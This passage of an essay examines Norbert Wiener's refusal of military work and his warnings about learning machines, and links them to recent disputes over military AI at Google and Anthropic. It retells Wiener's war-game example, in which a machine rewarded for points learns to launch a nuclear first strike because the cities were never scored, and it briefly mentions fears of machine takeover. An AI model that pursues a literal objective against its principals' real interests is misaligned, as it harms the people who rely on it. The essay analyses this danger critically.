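Speed makes this more dangerous, because even if people can eventually understand everything a machine does, they may not understand it in time to stop it. Wiener compares the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease of the nervous system in which the patient's muscles work but he cannot sense their position, so he cannot stand up. An off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should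 have stopped six months earlier. The example suggests that slow machines can be dangerous too, if nobody is checking the right thing.

His favourite illustration was "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A father is given a talisman that grants three wishes and asks for £200. A man from the factory where his son works comes to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. The parents wish their son back, then use the last wish to send away the ghost that knocks at the door. Wiener concludes that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

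### The war game

The most serious case Wiener considers is a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be gone before the machine had enough examples. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write down what counts as winning.

Suppose the rules award a point for every enemy missile base destroyed and deduct a point for every base lost. Holding fire scores zero. Striking first destroys 90 enemy bases and loses 60, along with every city on both sides. The score is plus 30, so the machine learns to strike. It has followed the rules correctly, since the cities were never part of the score. More practice makes things worse, because the machine gets better at finding such victories. In Wiener's words, it may win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival.

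The obvious fix is to count survival as part of victory. Deducting 1,000 points for losing the cities would lower the score for striking first to minus 970, and the machine would hold fire. But somebody has to choose the deduction, and Wiener points out that there are no experts in war between two nuclear powers, because nobody has fought one. People can only guess how much hunger, disease and demoralisation would follow. He adds that those who guess the least damage get to look patriotic, while generals and missile companies have an interest in believing that such a war still makes sense. "Failsafe" devices, designed to fail harmlessly, help only against dangers already recognised.

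Wiener had no evidence that either superpower was building such a machine. He wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and Russia were toying with the idea. The example is still useful because it does not depend on the machine being malicious or miswired.

He also thought that some people, whom he called gadget worshippers, would want to hand over decisions like this. They admire machines for their speed and accuracy, and because a machine never talks back. Wiener suspected that they also want to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision by passing it to a device that they don't fully understand but that seems objective. He admitted that this motive was hard to prove in any particular case. He compared this evasion to issuing blank cartridges to some members of a firing squad, and to Adolf Eichmann's defence at his trial. He was now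 warning people not to leave machines the kind of judgments that he had refused to leave to officials in the 1947 letter.

Wiener recommended systems in which people and machines work together, rather than a ban on the machines. One example was a translation program that offers several versions of a sentence and leaves the choice to an expert. He opposed medical programs that complete a diagnosis without a doctor. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness".

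### Samuel's objection

Samuel himself, the best-placed critic of the 1960 paper, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he writes that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

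Wiener answers this in *God & Golem, Inc.*, though without presenting it as a reply to Samuel. He grants that in one sense the designer has built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence, but says this doesn't mean the designer has foreseen all its new habits. A designer who had foreseen them would have no trouble beating the machine.

Wiener has the stronger argument in this exchange. Samuel is right that a checkers program has no will of its own, but the bottle factory and the war game don't require one. In both cases the machine carries out its instructions faithfully, and the trouble comes from the subsidiary intentions that Samuel mentions. Samuel's complaint is a fairer criticism of other parts of the paper, where Wiener compares machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters and says that the takeover by machines imagined by the novelist Samuel Butler is coming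 nearer. Those passages do sound like claims about machines with wills of their own.

Two decades later, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 paper of Wiener's. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. He added that the automatic factory, as Wiener imagined it, still did not fully exist. This counts against Wiener's forecast to Reuther, which covered the twenty years to 1969. It is much weaker evidence against his warning about machines that pursue goals literally, because by 1981 hardly anyone had put a learning machine in charge of anything important.

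### What the refusal cost him

Noble writes that MIT came to receive over 90% of its research support from the Department of Defense, so Wiener's refusal to take military money shut him out of most of the funded work there. He kept his professorship, but according to MIT Technology Review, he became estranged from many colleagues and from developments in automation and computing.

Cybernetics continued without Wiener. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine cites the historian Ronald Kline, who found that in the 1950s the field in America was based at two laboratories with military funding, MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics and the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. Wiener had hoped to avoid the military by working on living things, but the military was also paying for some of that research, as it did at the Biological Computer Laboratory.

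Kline also argues that Wiener might have won more acclaim if he had continued with military projects. This is hard to test, but he did receive the National Medal of Science near the end of his life. More plausibly, he lost influence over the field. Triclot thinks that the split between cybernetics and artificial intelligence in the mid-1950s resulted partly from Wiener's politics, because he had left computing to avoid its military sponsors.

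Wiener's isolation also had a private cause. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch had moved to MIT to work with him on the brain, but in 1951 Wiener suddenly broke off all contact with McCulloch and his group. A biography that Dyson reviewed blames Wiener's wife, who is supposed to have told Wiener falsely that members of the group had seduced their daughter. Dyson points out that the story comes from a single informant, ten years after the event. The break had nothing to do with military money, but because of it Wiener lost some of his closest collaborators in the kind of research he had chosen as an alternative to war work.

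Dyson goes too far in saying that it ended Wiener's foray into biology. Wiener later worked on artificial limbs, and in *God & Golem, Inc.* he describes a hand that picks up electrical signals from the muscles left in an amputee's forearm and uses them to control motors. Pressure gauges in the fingers could drive vibrators against the skin of the stump, so the wearer would regain some sense of touch.

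## The letter as a precedent in debates about AI

Writers on AI who mention Wiener often cite his later warnings about machines rather than the 1947 letter. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, quotes the phrase "the purpose put into the machine" from Wiener's 1960 paper in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where he argues against giving machines fixed objectives. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* uses the same paper to present Wiener as a forerunner of Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both well known for warning about AI. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener*, highlighted Wiener's comparison of automatic machines to slave labour.

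Someone could accept all of this and still design missiles. A smaller group of writers cites the letter for its main subject, which is what scientists should refuse to do.

### Who cites the letter

Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017) quotes the letter at length and presents Wiener as a model for scientists who speak out. The essay connects him with later protesters such as the writer Lewis Mumford, who wrote to President Johnson in 1965 to oppose the Vietnam War. It then discusses the partnership that Facebook, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon had formed to deal with AI's ethical problems. It criticizes the companies for expecting the public to trust them to regulate themselves, and argues that Wiener would not have been satisfied.

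That is probably right about Wiener, but the letter only partly supports it. He attacks military secrecy there, but he also claims a right to withhold his own work, the same right a secretive company might claim. The memoir, which the essay also quotes, is better evidence, because in it he decides to publicize the new developments as much as he can.

Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, who wrote a biography of Wiener, also cite the letter in Technology and Society, alongside his fears about learning machines and modern cyberweapons. They write that he declared he would no longer allow militarists to use any of his work and urged other scientists to join him. Both claims are too strong. Wiener wrote that he did not "expect" to publish anything harmful, and he left other scientists to make up their own minds rather than calling for collective action.

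The cryptographer Rogaway lists the letter in *Beyond Computer Ethics*, the reader for a course he taught at the University of California, Davis. He puts it under "The Imperative to Act", directly after a news story about Google employees who resigned over a Pentagon contract, and not in the separate part on surveillance, machine learning and AI. He therefore seems to value the letter more as an example of conduct than as a text about computers.

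Rogaway's reasons for reshaping his ethics course help explain why he chose the letter. In *Can Ethics Be Taught?*, Rogaway (2025) recalls that the United States was bombing Afghanistan and computer science students were taking jobs at Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, while their ethics class discussed software piracy. He taught about 700 students over twenty years. He doubts that moral philosophy makes anyone behave better, so he looked for material that would make students feel something. Wiener's letter refusing a missile engineer's request suits that purpose well, even if some of its claims about missiles are exaggerated.

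Cao (2025), in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate*, instead connects Wiener's wartime mathematics to chatbots. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. Cao argues that this is extrapolation in Wiener's sense. On this view, a chatbot that invents a reference is working as designed, because it has extended a series plausibly.

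Wiener did treat messages as time series in Report 370, so his work has a real but loose connection to language models. His predictor returns a single number and is judged by its squared error. A language model uses a far more complicated function, with billions of adjustable weights, to give a probability to every possible next token. Squared error would make little sense here, since there is no word halfway between "cat" and "Tuesday". Claude Shannon's 1948 model of English is a closer ancestor. It treated English as a sequence of symbols whose probabilities depend on the symbols before them.

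Cao reasonably reads the letter as a sign of troubled conscience and of a turn away from war. Cao also thinks that the public edition of Report 370 in 1949 helped the American state draw attention away from the bomb and towards civilian technology. The article gives no direct evidence of that motive, and a book that Cao admits was hardly meant for non-specialists would have made poor propaganda. The article also describes the wartime problem as predicting missiles, but Wiener was predicting aircraft. Missiles became relevant only when someone else wanted his paper.

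Other writers on ethics in computing and mathematics leave out the letter where it would have been useful. In *The History of Digital Ethics*, Müller (2022) quotes *Cybernetics* and *The Human Use of Human Beings* in his account of the post-war decades but does not mention the letter. He says that the atomic bomb was a starting point for Wiener's critical view of technology, citing a passage in which Wiener says he saw the social importance of the new machines "long before Nagasaki". That passage suggests that Wiener's critical view began before the bomb, and the letter would have been much better evidence for Müller's claim.

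*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) covers a subject close to Wiener's, though its introduction and table of contents do not name him. The course grew out of a nine-minute talk in October 2015, when Chiodo told Cambridge students on the day of a careers fair to think about who they might be giving their tools to. One lecture deals with the excuse that if you don't do it, someone else will. Chiodo's heading changes the ending to "someone else might (or might not)". This is also a good correction to Wiener, who reasoned that because others often make the same discoveries, suppressing them was impossible.

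Some commentators on AI and the military draw parallels with the Manhattan Project. Forever Wars' *America Doesn't Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To* compares Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) also draws its lesson for AI developers from the bomb project. The choice makes sense, since the head of an AI company has more in common with Oppenheimer than with Wiener, a mathematician who refused a request by letter.

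Nobody involved in the following cases seems to have invoked Wiener, so the comparisons with him are interpretation, not evidence that the letter influenced anyone. But Wiener refused to help a project, withheld a paper and explained himself in public all at once, and the comparisons help to separate these acts.

### Refusing to join a project

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. According to The Next Web, roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and at least 12 resigned. The signers wanted Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". In a passage reproduced in the Software Ethics Casebook, they wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". This is close to Wiener's view that giving someone information is a way of taking part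 in what they do with it.

Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance technology. Wiener's refusal achieved nothing comparable, because the aircraft company could get his paper without his help, while Google needed its engineers to keep working.

The victory didn't last. In 2026 Google agreed to let the military use its AI on classified networks. Nearly 600 employees signed a protest letter, and the number later grew to about a thousand, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. This time management replied in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the military. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, thinks that layoffs, cost-cutting and a crackdown on internal discussion have weakened employees' position. If she is right, the earlier protest succeeded largely because Google was afraid of losing people, and less because of the moral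 argument.

### Withholding results

To test this part of the comparison, suppose that an AI company used its models to find a weakness in a common encryption method, told the government about it and kept the details from everyone else.

Restricting access would be much more useful than Wiener's withholding. Other engineers already had his report, so keeping back a copy protected nobody. If few outsiders knew about the weakness, the restriction could delay attacks, which would help if people used the time to replace vulnerable systems.

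The secret might not last, because researchers in another laboratory or country could find the same weakness. Wiener gave up on suppression for much the same reason. This is a reason to hurry with the repairs, but it doesn't require anyone to publish an attack before they are ready.

The company in this example would also be trusting the government with its findings, whereas Wiener complained that scientists had put too much power in the hands of officials. Rogaway (2015), in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, argues that cryptography "rearranges power". A secret weakness does this directly, since anyone who knows about it may be able to read what other people think is private. Restricting the findings could therefore protect the public from criminals but not from the officials who knew about the weakness.

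### Explaining the refusal in public

In early February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he was quitting to study poetry. He warned colleagues in a letter that the world was "in peril" and counted AI among the dangers. His departure had no obvious effect on what the company built.

Wiener came close to a similar exit in 1945, when he wrote a resignation letter but never sent it. His published letter refused a particular request and gave reasons that readers could check, so Fenwick could answer him point by point. A general warning from someone who is leaving may be sincere and correct, but it gives critics less to test and colleagues who stay less idea of what to refuse.

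Even a detailed explanation may change very little. In a 2015 essay, Rogaway tried to persuade cryptographers to take responsibility for the political effects of their work. Ten years later, he reported invitations to speak, friendly emails and a wide readership in university classes. No cryptographer had openly disputed his central claims, but he saw no recognizable change in the field and gave the effort a B minus. The Maven petition did better, at least for a while. Its signers asked one employer for specific things, and that employer partly depended on their work.

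### The case for working with the military

Dario Amodei advocates military work and is also the best-known person to have recently refused some of it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he writes of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies against autocratic adversaries. He says that Anthropic was the first company to deploy frontier models, the most capable kind, on the government's classified networks. Customers there use them for intelligence analysis and simulation, among other things.

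The argument is serious because, if autocracies are going to use AI in war, democracies whose best engineers refuse to work on military AI will be easier to attack. Wiener had reasoned the same way about Germany. His later claim that missiles offered civilians no protection doesn't carry over to AI, since good military intelligence can help stop an attack. Military money may also pay for things that civilians want. The economist Vernon Ruttan, quoted in Technology and Society, doubted that the United States would have found the resources for technologies like the internet without at least the threat of a major war.

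Amodei nevertheless wanted Anthropic's contract to rule out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, but the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says AI Company 'Cannot In Good Conscience Accede' To Pentagon* (2026). He gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. Officials also threatened to use a Cold War-era law to force it to comply, according to Ford's *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (2026).

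Amodei refused the day before the deadline, and the Pentagon cut its ties with Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reported in late April that the two sides were disputing in federal court whether this was legal. Employees of competing companies had signed letters supporting Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told his staff he would seek the same limits, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). But OpenAI and xAI both agreed to put their models on classified networks, so the military still had access to AI models.

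Amodei sounded like Wiener when he said he could not "in good conscience" give way, but he was objecting to much less. He considers partly autonomous weapons vital and thinks fully autonomous ones may eventually be necessary. Briefly's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon's new terms, standing firm on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that he refuses them now because he considers current AI too unreliable. A better model would answer that objection, whereas Wiener's objection to missile work did not depend on how accurate the missiles were.

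Many AI researchers draw similar distinctions between uses. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics. Wiener, who later refused to take any military money, went much further than most of these researchers.

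The Google employees who protested in 2026 answered people like Amodei by pointing out that classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so a supplier can't see what the military does with its models or stop it. They concluded that the only way to be sure of avoiding harmful uses was to reject all classified work. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that Google's agreement gave the company no veto over how the military used its models.

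This is a strong objection to a contract without enforceable limits. Amodei gives good reasons for thinking some military uses of AI are worthwhile, but a supplier also needs some way to confine its models to those uses, and Anthropic lost its customer when it asked for written limits. The drawback of the employees' position is that it also rules out defensive work. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how likely the harmful uses are, which people outside the classified networks are badly placed to judge.

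Parnell is also right that in a democracy, elected governments should decide how to fight wars, rather than software companies. This is a reason for a company not to interfere with operations after it has agreed to help, but it doesn't oblige the company to agree. Wiener claimed a say only over whether he would help, never over what the Army did with other people's mathematics.

### One professor and a large company

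The closest match to Wiener in AI is probably Benjamin Kuipers, also a professor. In the late 1970s, he held a postdoctoral post on a grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He found that the main interest in his work on cognitive maps, or how a mind represents the space around it, came from military agencies that wanted intelligent cruise missiles. He decided not to take military funding and explained why in an essay. He later chaired a computer science department, so refusal need not end a career in AI, though his case can't show how many other careers it would have ended.

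Most people who build large AI models are in a different position from Wiener, who had a secure post at MIT and owed the aircraft company nothing. An engineer at an AI company works under contract in a large team, and one who refuses an assignment may lose the job while a colleague takes over the work. An individual who refuses therefore risks more than Wiener did in 1947 and may achieve even less. Employees can achieve much more than he did, as the Maven protest showed, but only if enough of them refuse together. Wiener's appeal for independent decisions offers little help with organising a joint refusal.

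A company that sells access to an AI model over the internet has far more control over how its work is used than Wiener had. Once an engineer had Report 370, Wiener could not take it back or find out what it was for. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, are similar once a company has published them, because anyone can copy them. But a company that keeps the weights and sells only access can watch for misuse, refuse particular requests and cut off a customer. It is also harder for such a company to say that its responsibility ended at the sale. The company loses much of this control when the model runs on a classified network.

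It is also harder to tell what a customer wants a model for than it was for Wiener, whose correspondent had said that he was working on missiles. *Tech workers revolt*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that AI has made it less clear what counts as a weapon, since the same image-processing software can have peaceful uses and help the military choose targets. A rule against building weapons may therefore miss the systems that matter most, but extending it to anything useful to an army would cover almost all of AI.

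Institutions can adopt a refusal as policy, and some did so soon after Wiener's letter. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi et al., 2025) describes how the Science Council of Japan pledged in 1950 never to do research for war, and how the founding convention of CERN, the European physics laboratory, excluded military work in 1954. Such rules spare scientists from having to decide alone, and they can last. The Japanese council reaffirmed its pledge in 2017, two years after the defence ministry began to fund university research.

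Such policies are not permanent, though. In 2024 the directors of DESY, a German research centre with a similar rule, asked whether it was still appropriate, and opponents of a change started a petition. Google's 2018 principles did not prevent its 2026 agreement. A policy also binds people who had no part in making it, whether it forbids military work or commits the company to it. Wiener had objected to censorship in which he did not participate, and employees whose managers decide these questions without consulting them could make the same complaint.
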